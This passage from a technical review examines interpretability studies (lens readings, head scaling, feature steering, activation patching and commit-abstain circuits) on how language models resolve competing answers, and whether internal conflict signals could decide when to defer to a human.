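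Kim and colleagues also measured *prediction depth*, the layer at which the leading answer changes for the last time. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. According to the paper's text, 97% of the correlations between prediction depth and error are positive and 80% are below 0.3, but in its table of 85 combinations of model and dataset, 81 are positive (95%), 58 are below 0.3 (68%) and the highest is 0.48.

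If half the answers are wrong and prediction depth follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and 0.1 to about 0.56. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, a score needed an AUROC of about 0.61 to save any money, which the stronger correlations exceed. However, all the answers in that example had the same output confidence, and Kim and colleagues did not hold confidence fixed. Hard questions may lead to both late commitment and low confidence. Belrose and colleagues found that prediction depth in Pythia 12B was greater on questions that the model took longer to learn in training, which also suggests that it measures difficulty.

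Averaging could also hide a minority of overrides. Suppose that at some layer the eventual wrong answer has a probability of 60% in ordinary errors but only 7% in overrides, where the right answer still leads. If overrides made up a tenth of all errors, they would lower the average curve for wrong answers at that layer only from 60% to 54.7%.

The logit lens shows a similarly abrupt shift to the final answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. It defines the *hard decision layer* as the layer where the model's eventual answer rises most in the ranking of options. Before this layer, accuracy is mostly close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

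| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

The leading answer continued to change after the hard decision layer in every model except Qwen, where it was nearly fixed, and the changes helped on average. A policy that deferred whenever the leading answer changed late would therefore send people many answers that the last layers had corrected. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a clear loss. This was Llama on graduate-level questions, where accuracy was 41% from the hard decision layer on, then fell to 32% at the output. With only 100 questions, the drop could be partly chance, and it disappeared after fine-tuning.

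The jump may also mark where the model converts its choice into a letter rather than where it chooses. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled another dataset's options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually, to 57% after the hard decision layer and 77% at the output. With letters, it had already reached 70% after that layer and ended at 72%.

Results are similar for short factual questions without answer letters. In four models, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) found only a weak trace of the answer in the first half to two-thirds of the layers, and then the answer appeared at a single layer. Wrong answers appeared the same way. In near misses, the right answer ranked second at that layer. These near misses show conflict between candidates but not an override, and the conflict might still be visible in the output probabilities.

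### Misled models and missing knowledge

These results may be compatible, because they concern different errors. Halawi and colleagues, Liu, and Sandoval all studied tasks on which the same models did better with another prompt, so the models had at least some of the information they needed. Benchmarks also contain questions that a model has no basis for answering, and on those the middle layers contain no right answer for later layers to override. Kim and colleagues treat wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge, and call for further tests on errors made when the model has the relevant information.

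One of their own results fits this explanation. The delay before wrong answers settled was longer on datasets where the model performed better, and errors on those datasets are less likely to come from complete ignorance. But the trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and the two largest did not show it. The choice of lens is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, since the override that Halawi and colleagues found also appears with the tuned lens.

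Still, a model can have the right information and answer incorrectly without a late override, as Llama-3.1-70B did when it agreed with users. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips that a model answered correctly from the sound but incorrectly from a text caption. In 59% of these errors, the wrong concept was already dominant within the first fifth of the network, and the later layers never revised it. A late override can also happen when nothing in the prompt is misleading, as when Llama-3.2-3B replaced a correct count in a late layer in the repeated-word example.

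None of these studies made a direct comparison, which would involve sorting one model's errors by whether it answers the same question correctly under a neutral prompt, then reading both groups with the same lens. The share of errors that are overrides matters for deferral because if only 40 of a system's 200 errors were overrides, even a perfect override detector would miss the other 160.

Such a detector would also have to ignore correct late reversals, such as when a model suppresses a word it was told not to use. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell in trials where the model avoided the word, but kept rising in trials where the model used it. Flagging late reversals would therefore have sent the successful trials to a human instead of the failures.

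### Limits of the lenses

The logit lens assumes that the vectors in the middle layers already have the format the output step expects, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as a critical limitation. Belrose and colleagues measured how much the lens's average prediction differs from the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

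Because of this bias, the lens reading for an answer can change even when the model's support for it does not. If the reading for "Istanbul" rises by ten points between layers 18 and 24 on every question, the same rise on the question about Turkey is not evidence of competition. Subtracting the average reading at each layer would remove a constant bias, much as the median does in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues.

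The bias also affects the layer at which an answer seems to emerge. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned correction raised the accuracy of middle-layer readings from 5–8% to 30–36% and made the relevant computation visible six layers earlier. The choice of lens matters less in some settings. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes/no questions had little effect on the results.

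Disagreement in the earliest layers means little. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that these layers favour frequent tokens as statistical guesses before the model has processed much of the context. Later layers replace most of these guesses. A conflict score that counted every change in the leading answer would mainly measure these routine replacements.

The tuned lens removes much of the bias but creates a different problem for measuring conflict, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If states like the one at layer 18 in the Turkish example usually lead to "Istanbul", the lens can learn to predict "Istanbul" there, and its readings won't show the override. This may have contributed to the parallel curves that Kim and colleagues found. But Belrose and colleagues could still see the effect of false examples in prompts, perhaps because they had trained their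 lenses on ordinary text, where such prompts are rare.

Both lenses can also miss information that the model can use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) changed models' activations by adding vectors that represent a task. A Llama model then named countries' capitals with 88% accuracy, while either lens found the answer in only 5.6% of cases. Of 14 combinations of task and model with such a gap, 13 still had one with the tuned lens. However, this version of the tuned lens could only stretch and shift each coordinate separately, so unlike the full matrix, it could not correct for rotation between layers.

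Even at the last layer, a model's state can contain information that a lens doesn't show. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied prompts with competing variables and trained a probe on trials where the model gave the wrong value. In one condition, the probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A lens applied to the same state gives the model's wrong answer as its top reading.

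Reading one token at a time can also miss an answer or fail to distinguish between candidates. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that a middle layer might give more weight to "b" or "second" when the lens measures only "B". A longer answer may begin with a word such as "The", which fits every candidate. In their brief test on maths word problems, where the model writes out a solution, the model's abrupt commitment to an answer was less pronounced than with multiple-choice questions. Systems that write whole sentences would need a way to identify the tokens at which candidate answers differ.

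Lens readings are also only correlational. A fall in the right answer's probability doesn't prove that the model would have answered correctly without the last layers' changes. Testing that requires changing the internal state and seeing whether the answer changes.

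## Experiments that intervene on competing answers

If a losing candidate answer has support inside a model, weakening the winner should make the model produce the losing answer. Researchers have tested this by removing components, scaling them up or down, and replacing their output with output recorded in another run. Replacement gives the weakest evidence that two candidates coexist, because the new answer may come from the inserted output.

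### Scaling single attention heads

The easiest way to create a conflict between answers is to put a false statement in the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used nearly 63,000 prompts that begin with a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 384 attention heads, answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the memorised city 43%.

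Yu and colleagues looked for heads that favour one city by multiplying each head's output by both cities' rows of the unembedding matrix. The difference between the two results is the head's direct contribution to the gap between the logits. They then multiplied the value vectors of promising heads, which carry the information a head moves, by a factor α. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the contribution and a negative factor reverses it. With α = −0.7 on a single head in layer 15, the model gave the prompt's city 86% of the time and the memorised one 4%.

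Removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to Warsaw's lead over London would lower that lead by 2.0. The reversed head also subtracts 1.4, so the lead falls by 3.4. Some of the switch therefore comes from an active push against Warsaw. But the model answered "London" rather than a third city, which suggests that London already had support of its own.

Increasing the share of memorised answers was harder. Strengthening the same head raised it only to about 50%, perhaps because facts also depend on the MLPs, which Yu and colleagues did not change. The head mainly promoted geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the same scaling made both kinds of answer less common and produced more invalid ones.

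*Competition of Mechanisms* used a wider range of facts and a smaller model, GPT-2 small. Each prompt begins with "Redefine:", followed by a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then the start of the same sentence again. GPT-2 completed all 10,000 sentences correctly without the false statement, but repeated the false answer 96% of the time when the statement was included. Two attention heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer. Removing both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

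That is a large relative drop, but it covers only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts, because the model already gave the false answer on nearly all the others. Strengthening the heads is more informative. Multiplying each head's attention to the false word by 5 raised the share of factual answers to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a range of multipliers.

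| Attention multiplier | Factual answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

At a multiplier of 100, the model mostly gives neither answer. Multipliers of up to 10 on randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, so the increase depends on these particular heads.

### Facts or copies

The two heads read the false word in the prompt and lower its score, but they don't raise the score of the true answer. They might do this to any word that the model is about to repeat, so these results may not show a contest between a remembered fact and a false claim, even though they look like one.

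McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already found this behaviour in the layer-10 head. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. To test this explanation, they deleted everything else the head does, and 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. They also found that the head improves the model's calibration by reducing naive copying.

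Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statements in the prompts with true ones. Strengthening the heads still made factual answers steadily rarer, which suggests that the heads oppose more than falsehoods. With a multiplier of 10, both models gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. When Pythia-6.9B did not give it, it mostly output "the" or "also".

One operation can produce both results. Suppose, for example, that the copied word has a logit of 15, the memorised answer 13 and "the" 12.5, and that the strengthened heads subtract 3 from the copied word's logit. If the copied word is false, it falls to 12 and the memorised answer has the highest logit. If the copied word is the true answer, it is the same word as the memorised answer, so subtracting 3 leaves "the" with the highest logit.

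Many of the "remembered" facts could also have been copied from the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer appears in the name of the subject, as "Apple" does in "Apple A5". With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the correct answer to 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. About five in six of its correct answers came from prompts that contained the answer, where both competing answers may have come from copying. Pythia-6.9B seems to rely more on memory. On prompts that don't contain the answer, the intervention raised its share of factual answers from about 30% to 40%.

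Strong opposition between heads may show only that the model is about to repeat a word from its prompt. If a conflict score built on these heads were used to decide when to defer, it could flag a correct answer copied from a reliable document as readily as a false one.

### Roles that change with the prompt

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads do not always favour the same source, which makes a conflict score harder to build. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, they listed the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When they replaced that sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same false claim, removal lowered the probability for two of the four heads. For one of them, the effect of removal changed from a 13-point increase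 to a 17-point decrease.

Interventions that work separately can also cancel each other. With the coherent paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changes in early layers alter what later heads receive, so a head's effect measured alone may not hold after other changes. Li and colleagues try to avoid this with JuICE, which records the outputs of selected heads in one run of the model and adds scaled copies of them in a second run.

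Subject matter has a similar effect. Campregher and colleagues found an attention head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the false answer on questions about places and the true one on questions about languages. Its contribution averages close to zero over the whole dataset, so a search for important heads could easily miss it.

Which answer a model gives varies just as much with changes in wording that provide no evidence about which answer is right. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' capitals experiment on 31 models, without intervening on heads. Rephrasing the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In other model families,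 such filler often lowered that share.

Some of the apparent conflicts also lacked a competing answer. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 never gave the right author, even when the prompt contained no false statement. When they followed a false statement, there was probably no memorised answer for it to override.

### Steering features

A head often carries several kinds of information at once. Researchers can separate these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an internal state h as a combination of many *features*, of which only a few are active at a time:

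z = σ(W(h − b) + b′)

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ + b

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is, fᵢ is the direction it adds to the state, and σ keeps zᵢ from going below zero. Training fits W, b, b′ and the directions fᵢ so that the sum reproduces h with few active features. Each feature then tends to correspond to one recognisable property.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used such features to control whether a model answered from the prompt or from memory. They gave the model questions with passages that contradicted its memorised answers, and sorted the questions by which source it followed. They then kept the features whose activity carried the most information about that choice. They called the features that were more active when the model followed the passage "prompt features", and the rest "memory features".

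To steer towards memory, the method lowers the activity of prompt features and raises that of memory features. Let z be a feature's current activity, c a prompt feature's average activity when the model follows the passage, and m a memory feature's average activity when the model follows memory. The edit subtracts min(z, c) from each prompt feature and adds max(m − z, 0) to each memory feature. For example, it subtracts 2 from a prompt feature with an activity of 3 and an average of 2, and adds 1 to a memory feature with an activity of 0.5 and an average of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues convert these amounts back into directions, multiply them by a chosen strength and add the result to h. To steer towards the prompt, they swap the two groups.

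The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each source on NQSwap, a set of questions with contradicting passages.

| Model | Memorised answer, unsteered | Memorised answer, steered to memory | Prompt's answer, unsteered | Prompt's answer, steered to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 48% | 43% | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22% | 44% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 44% | 46% | 74% |

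For Llama-3-8B, the two steered figures add up to about 125%, so on at least a quarter of the questions, the model must have given the memorised answer under one edit and the prompt's answer under the other. The edits use averages from other questions and are unlikely to contain the specific answers. This is good evidence that both answers were available to the model at the same time on those questions.

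However, when Zhao and colleagues only removed the features of the unwanted source, the models gave neither answer on any question, so suppressing one answer does not necessarily produce the other. Adding only the features of the desired source worked worse than no steering. The method was most effective in the middle layers, where probes can also detect a clash between prompt and memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy (2026)* describes a simpler control that Minder and colleagues found in models fine-tuned to choose between the two sources. Moving the state along one direction in one layer acts as a continuous "knob". These features and directions select a source, so they may help little when both candidate answers come from memory.

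### Candidate words in a poem

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies competing answers that are specific words. Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and replaces the MLPs' computation with 30 million features. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, its second line ended with "a starving rabbit".

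At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the chosen word 70% of the time.

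The suppression result is more relevant here because "habit" was already active before the researchers intervened. But it is a case study, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder misses some features.

Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), weakening the features for one rhyme and strengthening those for another at the end of a couplet's first line changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and could change the rhyme only by intervening right before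 the rhyming word. Replacing the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The rhyme was easier to detect in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line. A conflict score based only on probe readings could therefore count candidate answers that don't influence the output.

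The poem also shows that competing candidates can be harmless. Both "rabbit" and "habit" complete the couplet acceptably, so a model that deferred whenever two words were active would defer to a human unnecessarily.

### Two memorised facts

When both answers come from training, the prompt contains no false sentence for the model to copy or suppress. *Where Knowledge Collides* created this situation with biographies of fictional people. For 1,000 people, the training data contained two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. Another 1,000 people had a single biography. The study trained four open models on this mixture, and trained a clean version of each on the same data without the second biographies.

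The main method was *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. In the standard form, the other run uses a prompt about a different person, who attended the first university. Patching this way also brings in other differences between the two people, so the study also took outputs from the clean model running on the same prompt. In both forms, a patch succeeded if it made a model that had named the second university name the first.

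Patching whole attention layers worked best in the last few layers of every model. Replacing the best layer's outputs with those from the clean model changed 21% to 67% of answers about the fictional people, but only 14% to 43% on DynamicQA, a dataset about real subjects. Even the DynamicQA conflicts were partly artificial, because the study created them by swapping facts in the texts and then training on both versions.

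However, a patch may succeed only because it carries the first university to the output. Two of the study's other interventions avoid this problem. One removes the 30 heads that contribute most to the model's answer, and the other uses JuICE to amplify heads that already favour the competing answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Fictional: remove 30 heads | Fictional: remove only one-sided heads | Fictional: amplify rival | Real: remove 30 heads | Real: amplify rival |
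|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 | 66.9 | 96.0 | 43.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 51.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 33.1 | 48.3 |

The second column shows the results when any head that contributes strongly to both facts is left in place. Removing a shared head weakens both facts, which probably explains why sparing these heads made removal much more effective in three of the models. In OPT-2.7B, removing an average of about 14 one-sided heads brought out the other memorised fact almost every time, so the model already had support for that fact even though its original answer didn't show it.

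For real subjects, one-sided heads were rarer, and removing only those heads was no more effective than removing all 30. Facts about real subjects appear in many contexts in the original training data, so support for them may be more spread out.

The study also looked for a fixed set of heads that handles conflict in general by patching the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. This changed 5% to 52% of the answers about fictional people and 3% to 29% of those about real subjects. The search was coarse and ignored the MLPs, so a shared circuit may still exist. If there is none, a deferral system could not monitor the same few heads on every question. It would have to identify the candidate answers first, then find the heads that support each one.

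### The strength of a contest as a warning

The size of the smallest intervention that flips the answer could serve as a conflict score. In the hypothetical question about the capital of Turkey, "Istanbul" leads "Ankara" by 3.5 at the output, and one late MLP adds 4.1 to that lead. Removing the MLP would put Istanbul 0.6 behind, if nothing else changed. On another question, the same lead might come from seven components that add 0.5 each, and removing any one of them would still leave a lead of 3.0. Output confidence is the same for both questions, but the first answer depends on a single component.

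However, other components do change when one is removed, often in ways that compensate for the missing part. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and copy suppression is one cause. Suppose one head adds 5 to a word's logit by copying it, and a later head subtracts 2 to suppress the copying. If the first head is removed, the second has no copying to suppress, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair to this effect in a task where GPT-2 small has to name the right person in a sentence. A score based on removing components could therefore make an answer look more secure than it is.

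None of these experiments tested whether easily flipped answers are wrong more often. In most of them, the researchers decided in advance which candidate was wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example where the stored answer can be the wrong one. The prompt mentions Spain's victory over Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, but a model trained before the match may have Argentina stored as world champion. The two answers then compete as they do in the Poland and London example, except that here the model should follow the prompt.

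A direct test would apply the same intervention to ordinary questions that a model answers with equal output confidence, then compare the error rates of the answers that flip and those that do not.

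## Experiments on the choice between answering and abstaining

"I don't know" is also a candidate answer, and it is easier to monitor than a rival fact because it is a candidate on every question. Rival facts differ between questions, so a system has to identify them each time. If "I don't know" often has strong support just before a model makes something up, a system could use that support to decide when to call a human.

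### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories and came from the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on an invented player, "Wilson Brown", and on slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

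These features influence whether the model answers. The chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refused some of 100 questions about unknown names without any intervention. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly all of them. When they edited the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but it reduced refusals only slightly over all 100 questions. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is a very strong intervention. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

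The unknown-name feature also weakens the competing answer. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to names the model recognises. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer is the default. Features for known names suppress this default, and the model can invent an answer when they suppress it wrongly. For example, a name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has stored almost nothing about the person. The model then gives its best remaining answer, even if it is a guess. There may be little conflict left to measure, because "I don't know" is no longer a competing answer. A deferral score would have to detect that the name is familiar but the answer has little support.

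A model can also recognise a name but have a false fact stored about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the model, working in Arabic, confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the recognition features works on this false fact too. A rule that deferred only on unfamiliar names would not defer on this question.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right from wrong answers when the model does not refuse. The best one, measured just before the answer, separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on text about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They didn't compare the feature with output confidence, so it may add no further information.

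### Dividing the margin among components

Nguyen and colleagues studied how answering and abstaining compete in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions were unanswerable. The unanswerable ones from the KUQ dataset are about unsolved problems or future events, those from SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not support an answer, and those from MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

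Their margin is how far the leading answer token is ahead of the leading abstention token. The abstention list has 17 tokens, including "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as the start of an answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response 97.6% of the time.

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones, so they erred in both directions. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions and towards answering only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones.

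Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin splits into one contribution per component:

margin = κ + Σₖ vₖ, where vₖ = (u_c − u_a) · cₖ

Here cₖ is the output of attention head or MLP k, u_c and u_a are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the leading answer token and the leading abstention token, and κ collects the remaining terms. A positive vₖ favours answering. The calculation treats the final normalisation as fixed.

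To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the gates, in three steps:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued training with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed anyway, they called its component "abstention-promoting".
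3. Starting again from the first result, they added pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open anyway, they called its component "commitment-promoting".

The gates of irrelevant components follow the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that received the same label at least eight times. They call these components the *Commit-Abstain Circuit*. The circuit contains between 2% and 12% of a model's components, and their contributions alone give the right sign for the margin in 88% of cases.

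The two labels can mislead, because training responds to the difference between a component's average contributions on the two kinds of question, not to the sign of either average.

| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 | Commitment-promoting |

Nguyen and colleagues give the first case, and the second follows from the same rule. The first component always favours answering, most strongly on questions that have no answer, while the second always favours abstaining, most strongly when abstaining is correct.

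This may explain a result they call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all test cases switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. We would expect this if many of these components push towards abstention on unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting components also caused more switches to answering (17.1%) than to abstaining (7.8%), but in four of the ten models switches to abstaining were more common.

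### Whether abstention comes too late

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up early, while support for abstaining arrives late and is often too weak to overturn it. The best evidence for the late arrival is the running total of contributions on unanswerable questions, which does not depend on the labels. This total increasingly favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell, but not far enough for the model to abstain.

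The last part is true by definition, since the total has to end above zero whenever the model leans towards answering. The total also measures early layers against the final output tokens, so it can misrepresent them, as a logit lens can. The positions of the labelled components give mixed support. In Llama-3.1-8B, the abstention-promoting components come later by an average of 14% of the model's depth, but in Gemma-3-4B the gap is only 2%.

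The evidence that abstention is too weak comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of each group of components by factors of up to 1,000.

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |

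At a factor of 3, each group moves decisions in the direction its label suggests, with about equal strength. The asymmetry appears only at extreme factors. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components 1,000 times almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones by the same factor did not prevent many answers to unanswerable questions.

At that strength, normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream to almost nothing, so the model may no longer produce sensible text. Any token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, so a broken model will usually be counted as answering. The results at moderate factors are better evidence, and they do not show that abstention is weaker than answering.

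### A policy trained on the contributions

The separate contributions could still hold information that their sum loses, whatever the labels mean. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of each model's circuit, along with summary statistics such as their mean and spread, to predict whether a question was answerable. The table gives averages over the ten models and three datasets.

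| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, with a threshold of zero | 0.782 | 69% |
| Same network, random components outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69% |
| HaMI, a detector that reads full hidden states | 0.838 | 79% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 0.864 | 81% |

Accuracy is 12.2 percentage points higher than with the margin. Random components gave no such gain, so the choice of components matters. But HaMI performs almost as well without any circuit, which suggests that much of the information is available elsewhere in the model's internal state.

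Most of the improvement comes from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Since half the questions are answerable, the accuracy figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

Part of the accuracy gain may also come from a better threshold. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B's margin separates the two kinds of question well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but a threshold of zero is so strict that accuracy is only 60%. If the margins follow bell curves with equal spread, moving the threshold would raise accuracy to about 79%, the same as the trained policy. The increase in average AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.864, is a fairer measure of the added information because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

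The same case shows why higher accuracy may not make a better deferral policy. With a threshold of zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 3 of the 250 unanswerable test questions and withheld answers to 196 of the 250 answerable ones. The trained policy answered 64 unanswerable questions and withheld answers to 43 answerable ones. It would send 214 fewer questions to a reviewer but answer 61 more unanswerable ones. If answering an unanswerable question does more harm than about 3.5 extra reviews, the trained policy is worse overall, at least until someone makes its threshold stricter. On MuSiQue, the share of answered questions that were answerable fell in seven of the ten models.

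The gains also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising from 71% to 92% on KUQ but by only 7 or 8 points on the other two. The larger gain on KUQ may partly reflect wording, since questions about the future or unsolved problems may be phrased differently from ordinary ones. None of the baselines was a simple classifier of the question's text, which would have helped check this. Results on new datasets reduce this concern. Without retraining, the policy beat the margin on HotpotQA and SelfAware for every model, and so did policies trained for two larger models, with an average gain of 6.9 points. But SelfAware, where average accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, also includes questions with no definitive answer, as KUQ does.

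It is also unclear whether the policy detects conflict. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted contributions, achieved 10.6 of the 12.2 points. Such a model can learn to give some components more weight than others without responding to how strongly they disagree. Researchers could test the effect of conflict by comparing questions with the same margin but different levels of disagreement, such as one with contributions of +8 and −5 and another with +3 and 0.

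One of Nguyen and colleagues' case studies does show components strongly opposing each other while the margin is small. A passage about a Scottish election mentions that many key Labour figures lost their seats, and the question asks, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" In Ministral 3B, the circuit's contributions add up to −5.22, but other components bring the margin to about +1.4. The model responds that Labour's key figures did not return. The trained policy would have abstained, which is correct under the dataset's labels because the question has a false premise. But the model's response corrects the premise, so a user might prefer it to an abstention.

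### Changing confidence to change abstention

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the circuit separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but not whether it reveals wrong answers to the answerable ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers answerable questions. It turns SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a four-option test in which every question has a correct option.

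In the first of four phases, models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they calibrated using other questions, and separately asked each model to state its confidence in words. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

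However, the abstentions were not very selective. The table shows how much they improved accuracy. The last column estimates how often each model would have been right on the questions it declined, assuming the option to abstain did not change its other answers.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Coverage when allowed to abstain | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
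|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 43% | 69% | 60% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 56% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 73% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 18% | 77% | 66% |

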